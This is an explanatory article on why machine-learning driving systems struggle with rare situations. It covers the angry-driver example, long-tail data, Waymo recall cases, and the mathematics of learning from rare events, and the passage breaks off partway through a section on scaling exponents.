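# Why machine learning systems struggle with rare situations that people reason about easily

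## How can a situation be rare for a machine and ordinary for a person?

In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most systems that recognise objects in pictures use it, as do many that control robots and cars. These systems tend to do worse in the kinds of situations that seldom occur in their examples. People also learn from experience, but they can often cope with a scene they have never encountered by working out what is probably going on. Much of the debate about this difference concerns driving, where unusual moments are common and mistakes can kill.

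### The angry driver

Jalopnik's *Autonomous Vehicles Need To Learn How To Deal With Aggressive Drivers* opens with the typical case of a car that tailgates, darts between lanes and passes others on the shoulder. Suppose its driver is also holding down the horn. A driverless car's sensors measure the gap to the car behind, how fast that gap is closing and the other car's side-to-side movement, and if they include microphones, they also detect a long loud tone. A person in the same place concludes that the driver is angry and may soon do something worse, and keeps away.

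*Aggressive Driving and Road Rage* (Steinbach, Kasha and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American road-safety charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes group discussions with 53 people who admitted to driving aggressively. These drivers saw tailgating as an attempt to control their own driving, and one distinguished a quick honk from a ten-second blast. Another described meeting a reckless driver: "I definitely hang back. I get another lane." Others slowed down, pulled over or avoided eye contact, mainly because they feared the other person would turn violent.

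Someone watching from the next lane can't be certain that the driver is angry, though. The same people also drove aggressively because they were late for work, because a truck beside them made them nervous, or for fun. Keeping extra distance is sensible in all of these cases, so the motive hardly matters when deciding what to do next.

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put cameras and radar in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), drivers who were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated had nearly ten times the crash risk of alert, attentive and sober ones. People spend little of their driving time in these states. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, puts all impairment (drink or drugs, fatigue and emotion) at 1.92% of ordinary driving segments. Surprisingly,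 following too closely was rarely a factor in the crashes the institute analysed. The driver's state may matter more than the gap between cars, but other motorists usually can't watch the driver as the researchers could.

### Learning from examples

To train a model, engineers give it an input, such as a camera image, and compare its output with the answer they want. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. In *imitation learning*, the wanted answer is whatever a human driver did. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that a car trained this way drives like a competent person in common traffic. It falters on rare events because the recordings contain few or none, and because people react to them inconsistently. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which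 they train the model on rare events from the fleet and from simulation and reward it for safe outcomes.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations the training examples came from, together with how often each situation occurs. If a fleet records only sunny afternoons in a desert city, its training distribution has no snow and hardly any wet roads. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the situations the system encounters in use. *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018), an interview with the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, gives the example of an object detector that is right 80% of the time by day but might be right only 40% of the time on a rainy night. The way people drive can also differ from the training examples. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats his 2016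 warning that a system tested among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto may not work in New York.

The *long tail* is the large set of situations that are each rare but together not negligible. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a search of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult scenes, such as debris in the road or a cyclist losing control nearby. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out roughly 70% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, compares the tail to hay in a haystack rather than the usual needle, because it contains an enormous number of scenes that are hard to pick out from the uneventful ones around them.

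An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the system's training examples, and *OOD detection* means flagging such inputs while the system is running. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman describes data from dry and wet roads as two clusters of points. A damp road after rain lies between the clusters, and a system may treat it arbitrarily as dry or wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, so the system has no similar examples to rely on. Koopman also uses the example of a lottery, where a record of a million tickets would very probably contain no grand prize, although grand prizes are part of the game. Severe crashes are likewise part of ordinary driving but can be missing from a large sample of it.

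Some rare situations are *semantic anomalies*, scenes whose parts are all familiar but whose combination or meaning is unusual. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) cites Tesla cars that reacted to inactive traffic lights on the back of a truck, and others that braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. In each case the detector had correctly found a traffic light or a stop sign. When the researchers built similar scenes in a simulator, the simulated car stopped in places such as the middle of an intersection or the freeway. Koopman gives a subtler example of two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole, a driver should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the driver should stay put until the worker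 turns the sign round to "slow".

The angry driver is closest to this last type. Cars, short gaps, lane changes and horns are all common in driving data, but their combined meaning matters when they involve the same driver.

### Where the anger gets lost

A driving system has three tasks. *Perception* detects what is around the car and measures where it is and how fast it is moving. *Prediction* forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. *Planning* chooses the car's own path, which a controller turns into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers traditionally built a separate module for each task, which makes faults easier to trace. An *end-to-end* model is one learned system that runs from sensor data to driving actions, with all its parts trained together. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists having fewer components as an advantage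 of this design, because the links between modules are hard to build and maintain. The two designs still have features in common. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many current end-to-end systems keep internal representations of objects and maps, and train them to serve the final driving plan.

When the angry driver comes up behind a self-driving car built from separate modules, the perception module can correctly detect one car, four metres back and closing. But it typically outputs only a box, a position and a velocity, none of which can represent the driver's mood. The sound of the horn may never reach the other modules. Guan and colleagues complain more generally that planners often work from simplified descriptions that have lost information from the sensors.

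Prediction can fail even when its inputs are perfect. It may correctly forecast that the car behind will pull out and overtake, but the forecast ends after those few seconds. A person expects more trouble after that, because an angry driver may cut back in and brake hard. Planning can also fail even when the forecast is good. If the forecast contains no collision, a planner may not change lane or speed, whereas a person changes lanes just to get away from that driver.

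An end-to-end model has no such hand-offs, so the horn and the swerving could in principle influence the steering directly. Whether they do depends on the training examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the training signal weak because a driver can get through a scene in many acceptable ways, the recording shows only one of them, and a rare but important detail may not have affected it. If the recorded driver ignored the tailgater and drove on, that example doesn't help the model connect a horn with caution.

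Developers' categories can also leave out what a driver is thinking. Waymo's researchers sorted their difficult scenes into eleven groups, mostly by what was in the road and what manoeuvre it called for. One of their criteria covers a car that cuts across the lane "aggressively", but none covers the driver's state of mind. These labels are for a research dataset, so they don't show what Waymo's own cars can infer.

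A horn also conveys a message, which a machine can miss. *Driving While Human* (Everyday Sociology Blog, 2026) describes a Waymo reversing towards the writer's car. The writer honked, got no response, and had to reverse out of its way. This is a single anecdote, but a human driver would very likely have taken the horn to mean "stop, I'm behind you".

### Rare in the data and rare in life

Steinbach and colleagues also surveyed 3,020 American drivers about aggressive driving. Over the past year, 98% had seen others weave through traffic, 92% had had someone tailgate them, and 69% had heard another driver honk at them for a supposed fault. 96% admitted to at least one piece of aggressive driving, so most also know this behaviour from doing it themselves. It takes up few minutes of a driver's year and few miles of a driving log, but almost every driver encounters it at least once a year.

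People start learning about anger long before they encounter it in traffic. University of Washington's *Better safe than sorry* (2016) describes an experiment with 270 infants aged 15 months. Each infant watched one adult demonstrate a toy while a second adult reacted either neutrally or with a stern "That's aggravating!" The demonstrator then brought out a new toy, and the second adult was now calm. Infants who had seen the anger still tended to leave the new toy alone. In a further study of 72 infants, the second adult, again calm, asked for a turn with an attractive toy. Of the infants who had earlier seen this adult angry, 69% gave the toy up, compared with 46% of the others. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018), who ran these experiments, stress that the anger was never aimed at the infants, who only overheard it.

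The signs may appear even earlier. In *Infants predict expressers' cooperative behavior through facial expressions*, infants as young as six months looked longer when an angry-faced person helped someone than when a happy-faced person did, as though they had not expected it. The researchers concede that the novelty of the outcome might explain some of this. The 15-month-olds are better evidence. Like the driver, they behave as though someone who has been angry may be angry again, and they stay clear. But the driver has to infer the anger from a car's movements, while the infants could see a face and hear a voice.

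A situation is rare in the data when the training examples contain little of it, and rare in life when people have little experience of any kind that bears on it. Marcus gives the example of a parade, which is rare in the data but not in life. A driver who has never driven up to one can still see that there are a lot of people and that they should stop and wait. More ordinary situations can also be rare in the data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a thousand nine-second "long-tail" scenes. Night driving, overtaking and changing lanes are routine for many drivers, but all three count as long-tail there. Night driving counts because 88% of the scenes are from daytime, and the other two count for a similar reason.

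Other situations are rare for everybody. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where cars give way to crossing jets. He once came upon a person at the roadside and a dog up on its hind legs in the middle of the road. He had no similar cases to draw on, but he felt that something was off and slowed down. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he could not see, and driving between the dog and the person would have snagged it. It is much less obvious that people in general do better than machines in situations like these than in the case of the angry driver.

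### The dispute over "edge cases"

Engineers often call all of these *edge cases*, a term Koopman thinks does harm. In general engineering it means a problem at some extreme of operation, but the driverless-car industry has come to use it for anything unusual, and he accuses companies of using it to dismiss embarrassing incidents. He argues that severity matters as well as frequency, and that rare events are so numerous that nobody can ignore their combined risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that training reduces the average error, so a rare scene, such as a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, barely affects the average even if the system gets it wrong every time.

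Koopman would redefine an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent or omit, however common it is in the world. Though a yellow raincoat is nothing unusual, his team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. The definition is useful, but he takes it too far when he says that, equipment faults aside, every mistake a driverless car makes is by definition an edge case. If so, calling something an edge case cannot explain why the car got it wrong. His claim also assumes that the fault lies in too little training, which is disputed.

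### Four explanations

Four main explanations are possible for why a system misses something a driver notices immediately. More than one could be true, but they require different fixes.

The simplest explanation is that the system has had too few examples. Nebot and Berrio Perez lean toward this view, and most of the industry's practice of searching for rare scenes or simulating them is consistent with it. If they are right, enough recordings of angry drivers, with good responses to them, should enable the system to handle such drivers as well as people do. There is already some reason to doubt this, because the difficult 0.03% of just one set of Waymo's recordings comes to about 2,000 miles of driving.

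A system may also have the examples it needs but represent them wrongly. Most of these systems use a neural network, which turns each input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and works from that. If a hurried driver and an ordinary one end up with nearly the same numbers, later stages can hardly treat them differently. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a model that decides whether to stop or go by copying the cars around it, regardless of why those cars stopped. Training it on more recordings in which copying works would only reinforce the copying.

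A more radical view is that these systems lack *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. In Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist*, Barry Brown says that people can often tell from a car's speed and direction whether its driver is aggressive, hesitant or selfish, but that Tesla's Autopilot could not. Quartz's *Self-driving cars still can't mimic the most natural human behavior* blames a similar lack for an early crash in which a Google car wrongly predicted that a bus driver would yield. For a car that cannot infer that another driver is angry, the short gap, the swerving and the horn are three separate facts, none alarming enough to make it give up its lane.

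The remaining possible explanation is that the system doesn't detect when a situation is unfamiliar. In the interview with Davey, Ziebart complains that models keep making confident predictions in conditions they never trained for, where a person would slow down. A car that detected unfamiliar situations could keep clear of an angry driver without any concept of anger, much as Koopman slowed for the dog before he understood what was wrong. But the car might not detect that a honking tailgater is unusual, because the system has encountered each element of that situation many times before.

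## What has gone wrong when driverless cars met unusual situations?

The four explanations attribute failures to different causes, so it helps to know what a car's software was doing when it failed. For American driverless cars, the best public evidence is in recall filings. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, and describe the defect and the remedy. In robotaxis the defect is usually in the software, and the company can often fix it with an update, without bringing the cars in.

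The recent cases all involve Waymo, which operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By June 2026 The American Bazaar (2026) had counted six Waymo recalls, including some for low-speed collisions with chains, gates and telephone poles. Waymo filed two more in November. Waymo writes the recall filings that NHTSA publishes. It has the cars' logs, which outsiders lack, so it is best placed to know what happened, but it also has an interest in describing each fault as narrow and already fixed.

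### Two early crashes

In 2016, a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, hit a bus after its software wrongly predicted that the bus driver would yield. The software had evidently detected the bus, since it predicted what the driver would do.

A far worse crash followed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator separate from NHTSA, published the official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019), citing the NTSB's findings, reports that the car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first labelled her a vehicle. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes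 the agency's finding that the label then kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which left the system "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object".

The labels mattered because predictions of how an object will move depend on them. A vehicle in the next lane will normally stay in it, while a pedestrian may be crossing the road. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Uber had put a human operator in the car to catch such errors, but the police concluded that she was watching a television show.

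The NTSB also found that Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. People do this every day, so the omission illustrates Koopman's point that something common in the world can be missing from a system. More recordings might not have helped, because the engineers had not designed the software to consider such pedestrians.

### School buses

The clearest documented case of a driverless car misreading an intention involves school buses. Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Other states have similar laws. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia failed to do this. According to NHTSA, the car steered left around the bus and drove down its whole length, past the stop arm and close to children who were getting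 off.

Two months later Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It would then drive on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

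When the car was making way for the school bus itself, the software had presumably predicted that the bus was about to set off, although Waymo doesn't say so. A person knows that the bus has stopped to let children on or off, and that its driver wants everyone else to stay where they are. Making way would have been considerate if the bus had been waiting to pull out, but the car wasn't blocking it because the bus wasn't about to move.

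This case does not fit well with the idea that such failures come from having too few examples. The features for getting out of the way had been in the software before August and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour. It appeared when the company changed how the cars estimated intentions. The cars had a way to estimate what others wanted, but it gave the wrong answer about a very familiar vehicle.

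In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. This mainly fixes planning. A car might still wrongly infer that it is blocking the bus, but it should no longer act on that inference. The update also included other changes related to school buses that Waymo doesn't describe, so it may have corrected the inference too.

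Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were picking up and dropping off children, as The Robot Report describes. Waymo refused and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

That confidence now looks premature. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's update had adequately addressed the school bus safety violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the agency's notice, quotes Waymo's reply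 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not concluded that the update failed.

The later incidents may not have the same cause as the earlier ones. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes one of them. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The software had stopped the car and sent the right query, so the failure was human, though to a bystander it would have looked just like the failures of the previous autumn.

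### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive at speed into roadworks on a freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 such events. Six happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into a closed lane where work was under way.

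Waymo says that in the Bay Area events its software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. Waymo doesn't name the hazard. If a car steered between the cones to avoid, say, a slow vehicle ahead, it treated the closed lane as free space, even though that was the one part of the road where people were likely to be on foot.

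The events also came in clusters, with five in one day and then seven. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a set of cones, the next to arrive probably will too. Human drivers can copy each other's mistakes, but their habits differ.

Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, and began returning them on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks more reliably, rank them properly against other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in a work zone. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures in advance, so that its cars would depend less on reading signs.

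The incidents began again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the new recall documents that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three seem to be the cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but the later date fits better with local reporting.)

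California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED that Waymo's freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* also reports that, according to the department, these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, and pointed out that nobody was hurt at Burlingame, but it stopped driverless freeway trips in every city where it offered them. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

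On 19 November Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, numbered 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its entire fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), another Reuters report, says the company attributes the events only to "unusual circumstances" and is still working on a remedy. With so little detail, it is hard to tell whether the June update failed to fix the original fault or the cars met layouts of cones and signs that it didn't cover. Either way, the problem returned within five months, even though Waymo had studied 13 examples of it and written software specifically for it.

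### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to water too deep to drive through on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, their software could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

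In this case the sensors worked and the software recognised the flood. The car slowed down but kept going, a compromise that makes sense for a puddle. Ziebart and Koopman recommend slowing down when something seems wrong, but that was not enough here, because a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. A driver who can't tell how deep the water is has to decide whether to go on at all.

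Waymo's interim remedy uses weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times where faster roads are more likely to flood, without changing how the software makes decisions. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy. The report's chronology starts with the 20 April event, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April. That earlier case may have been on a slower road, which would put it outside the recall.

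### Police on the road

The day after the Burlingame incident, by Rivers's account, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a *traffic break*. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind it, which opens a gap ahead where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A video of an officer swerving in front of it spread widely online. California's regulator cited the incident as one of its reasons for the ban.

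In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article for the car site InsideEVs, Hogan treats this as a failure of common sense. He didn't know what a traffic break was when he first met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind because a police officer swerving about with lights on "probably isn't looking for a race". He concludes more broadly that driving is a social activity in which people wave each other on, read each other's faces and improvise when traffic lights fail.

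The traffic break is the case most like the angry driver, because in both another vehicle is weaving across lanes and the right response depends on why. It is also a semantic anomaly, since patrol cars, flashing lights and slow traffic are all familiar separately. Hogan's reaction supports the claim that people can respond well to a situation they haven't seen before. But it is one person's recollection, and a driver who raced past a traffic break would be less likely to write about it.

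Waymo's other November recall, also of 4,488 vehicles, concerns how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, describes a fault in software versions from before 17 September 2026. A car would stop when an officer signalled it to, but might then enter the intersection without permission. The recall followed a collision. According to Reuters, a Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

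Waymo's cars evidently recognized the gesture, since they stopped for it, but they apparently did not treat an instruction as still in force when the person who gave it was out of sight. If a truck passes between a driver and a police officer, the driver assumes that the officer is still there and still wants the car to wait. To do the same, a car needs very little insight into the officer's mind, but it must keep a record of what the officer wanted, separate from what its cameras show at that moment.

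### Which task failed

The table sorts these cases by the three tasks of a driving system. If the published cause is missing or ambiguous, the entry is inferred from what the car did.

| Case | Task that failed |
|---|---|
| Google car and bus, 2016 | Prediction |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Perception (unstable label), then prediction |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction, then planning |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | None of the three: a remote worker's mistake |
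| Ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Perception |
| Lane closures in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Perception, planning or both |
| Flooded lane, April 2026 | Planning |
| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Unknown |
| Rolling roadblock, November 2026 | Unknown, probably prediction or planning |
| Police hand signals, 2026 | Unknown, probably planning |

The Phoenix event is the only one explained entirely by a failure to recognise something. In most of the others, the car detected the important object (a bus, a flood or a police officer) but handled it badly. Better cameras or a better object detector would have done little to help those cars.

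The tasks are less separate than they appear in the table. Suppose the Waymo behind the traffic break had correctly predicted that the patrol car would keep weaving at low speed. Its planner might then have rated the shoulder a reasonable route past slow traffic. The system would still not have recognized that the officer was weaving to hold the car back. Engineers could call this a prediction failure, because the system did not infer the officer's purpose, or a planning failure, because it had no rule requiring it to stay behind police.

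The cases also suggest that the failures don't all come from a single missing ability. A person would have used "common sense" in each case, but that term is too broad to explain what went wrong. It covers an unread sign, a wrong guess about a bus and a poor decision about water, and Waymo repaired or tried to repair each with different changes. Hogan expects the company to work through the remaining problems "recall by recall". The first recalls for school buses and roadworks did not fully resolve those problems.

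Detecting that something was unusual was also not enough. The car in the flood had registered a possible danger, and the one in Austin had stopped and sent for help. These two cases suggest that a car facing an angry driver would need to recognize the situation as strange and also have a good response ready, such as changing lanes and letting the other driver go.

### How often these things happen

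A recall filing can show what went wrong in the software, if the company describes it frankly, and a series of filings and inquiries can show that a problem returned after a fix. Neither shows how often the problem occurs. Working out how often Waymo's cars drive into roadworks would require knowing how many they passed correctly, and the June filing doesn't include that number.

Even the number of failures is uncertain. Waymo reported 12 citations involving school buses up to mid-November 2025. Reuters reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Bot Mutiny found eight citations from Austin in NHTSA's summary, where the overall total is confidential. Some of the differences arise because a violation need not lead to a citation and the counts cover different periods.

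Some mistakes are also much more likely to be discovered than others. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to film drivers who passed it. The public learned about the rolling roadblock because another motorist was filming. If a Waymo misjudges an irritable driver on an empty street, the mistake goes unnoticed unless the company looks for it in its own logs. The absence of citations since March is also weak evidence, because a citation depends on somebody catching the car, and schools were closed for part of that time.

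Comparisons with people are harder still. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't include the figures. On that January morning in Austin, five other vehicles went past the same bus. People break the rule too, then, but one morning on one street isn't enough to tell whether they break it more often than Waymo's cars do. Waymo also claims to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that claim covers driving as a whole and could be true even if its cars reliably mishandled one uncommon situation.

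Such situations matter because the fleet is large. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation based on one incident, but thought others were very likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, a mistake that a car makes once in a million miles will happen about twice a week.

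## Why does more training data help so little with rare or changed conditions?

A fleet like Waymo's drives about a hundred million miles a year, so it records even a once-in-a-million-miles event about a hundred times. A person would probably need far fewer examples. But if engineers train a model on everything the fleet records, the miles without the event affect the model too. Two pairs of researchers have tried to prove that these ordinary miles outweigh the rare ones. Their mathematics is mostly sound, but it assumes conditions that engineers can often avoid. A change in conditions causes a different problem, because a system can then have plenty of examples that lead it to the wrong answer.

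### The curse of rarity

A training program adjusts a network's internal numbers, or *weights*, by estimating the *gradient*, which gives the size and direction of the change to each weight. The true gradient is an average over all driving, but the program averages over only a small batch of examples, so its estimate depends partly on which examples it happens to draw. The *variance* of the estimate measures how much it changes from batch to batch.

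*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, Nature Communications, 2024) assumes that only a fraction ρ of the examples is useful for learning about safety. The rest, the ordinary examples, push the weights up or down at random, and these pushes cancel out in the long run. Averaging all the examples in a batch gives one estimate of the gradient. Setting the ordinary examples' contributions to zero before averaging gives another. Both estimates are correct on average, but the first includes the random pushes, and Liu and Feng prove that its variance is at least 1/ρ times that of the second.

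The variance of each average is the mean of the squared gradients minus the square of their mean, all divided by the number of examples. Liu and Feng assume that the squared gradient is independent of whether an example is safety-critical. The critical examples then contribute a fraction ρ of the sum of squared gradients, so setting the other gradients to zero leaves only that fraction. The square of the mean is the same for both averages, so subtracting it can only widen the ratio between their variances.

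Suppose ρ is one in a million. The full average then has at least a million times the variance of the filtered one, and its typical error is at least a thousand times as large. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the full average needs at least a million times as many examples to have the same variance.

Liu and Feng describe this as variance growing "exponentially" with rarity, but that is because they define rarity as a logarithm, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of six. The description is also misleading because, under their own assumption, the full average gets no noisier as critical events become rarer. The filtered average gets less noisy, since more of its terms are zero. The signal is what weakens, because the useful part of the gradient shrinks in proportion to ρ while the noise stays the same. An earlier version of the paper (Liu and Feng, 2022)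 does mention this falling signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose ρ is one in a million. If the critical examples all push in roughly the same direction, the filtered average becomes informative after about 1/ρ examples, or a million, by which time it probably contains one or two critical ones. The full average needs about 1/ρ², or a trillion. Rarity alone makes the first million examples necessary, and not filtering multiplies that number by another million.

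Liu and Feng point out that the independence assumption is most plausible at the start of training, because the weights are then random and the gradients are arbitrary. It should become less accurate later, because a model that has learned ordinary driving makes small errors on it and large ones in the rare cases it still gets wrong. If the squared gradients of critical examples were a thousand times as large as those of ordinary ones, the factor of a million would fall to about a thousand. The curse should therefore weaken during training, unless ordinary driving keeps producing large gradients after the model has learned it.

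### Noise from ordinary driving

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that rare situations are harder to learn from data. Suppose changing lane and staying put are equally good, and a model correctly rates them as equally likely. Training still pushes the model towards whichever one the recorded driver chose, and the next recording may push it back. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua run Mobileye, which promotes its own alternative to simply collecting more data, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but their derivation is public and anyone can check it.

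They analyse a small network trained by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the basic form of gradient-based training. In 90% of the training examples, the network sees one common type of scene that has two equally correct answers, one of which is recorded at random. The other 10% consists of many rare cases, each with a single fixed answer. Every input is a list of d numbers, and the network has to learn each rare case along its own direction in that d-dimensional space.

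A rare case with probability p appears about pT times in T training examples. Each appearance moves the network's weights the same way along the relevant direction, so the signal is about pT.

The common examples push the weights in random directions. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters for this rare case. These small parts add up as a random walk, so after T pushes the noise along that direction is typically about √(T/d) times the size of one push.

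The signal-to-noise ratio is p√(Td). The network can learn the case reliably only when this ratio is at least about 1, so the number of examples, T, must be at least about 1/(d p²). For a one-in-a-million case and d = 1,000, that is a billion examples, of which a thousand show the rare case. This requirement grows with 1/p², as does the requirement for the full average in Liu and Feng's argument. The two arguments describe the same effect, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add a reason why it would persist late in training.

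To model a whole tail of rare cases instead of one, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a *Zipf distribution*, in which the case ranked i-th by frequency has a probability proportional to 1/i^β. Word frequencies in a text roughly follow this pattern. A smaller β means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability in very rare cases.

Suppose that the network has learned every case up to rank i and none beyond. Its error ε is the combined probability of all the cases it has not learned, which is roughly i^(1−β). Turning this around, the case it must learn next has a probability p of about ε^(β/(β−1)). Putting that into the formula for T gives

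T ≈ 1 / (d · ε^(2β/(β−1))).

When β = 2, the exponent on ε is 4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much. When β = 1.25, the exponent is 10, so halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes ten billion times as much.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua overstate this limit by calling it information-theoretic. In their model each rare case always has the same answer, so a program that stored every example would need to see each case only once. Hutter (2021) analysed such a program in *Learning Curve Theory* and found that it needs about ε^(−β/(β−1)) examples on noise-free Zipf-distributed data, which is half the exponent of their limit. For β = 1.25, a tenfold cut in error would then take 100,000 times as much data instead of ten billion. This still large increase comes from the tail alone, and the rest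 comes from the way SGD handles noise.

### Checking the exponent

To show that the problem is real, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law" for large language models. They say error falls as T^(−α) under this law, where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1, but that figure for α doesn't come from the Chinchilla paper. At α = 0.1, reducing the error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

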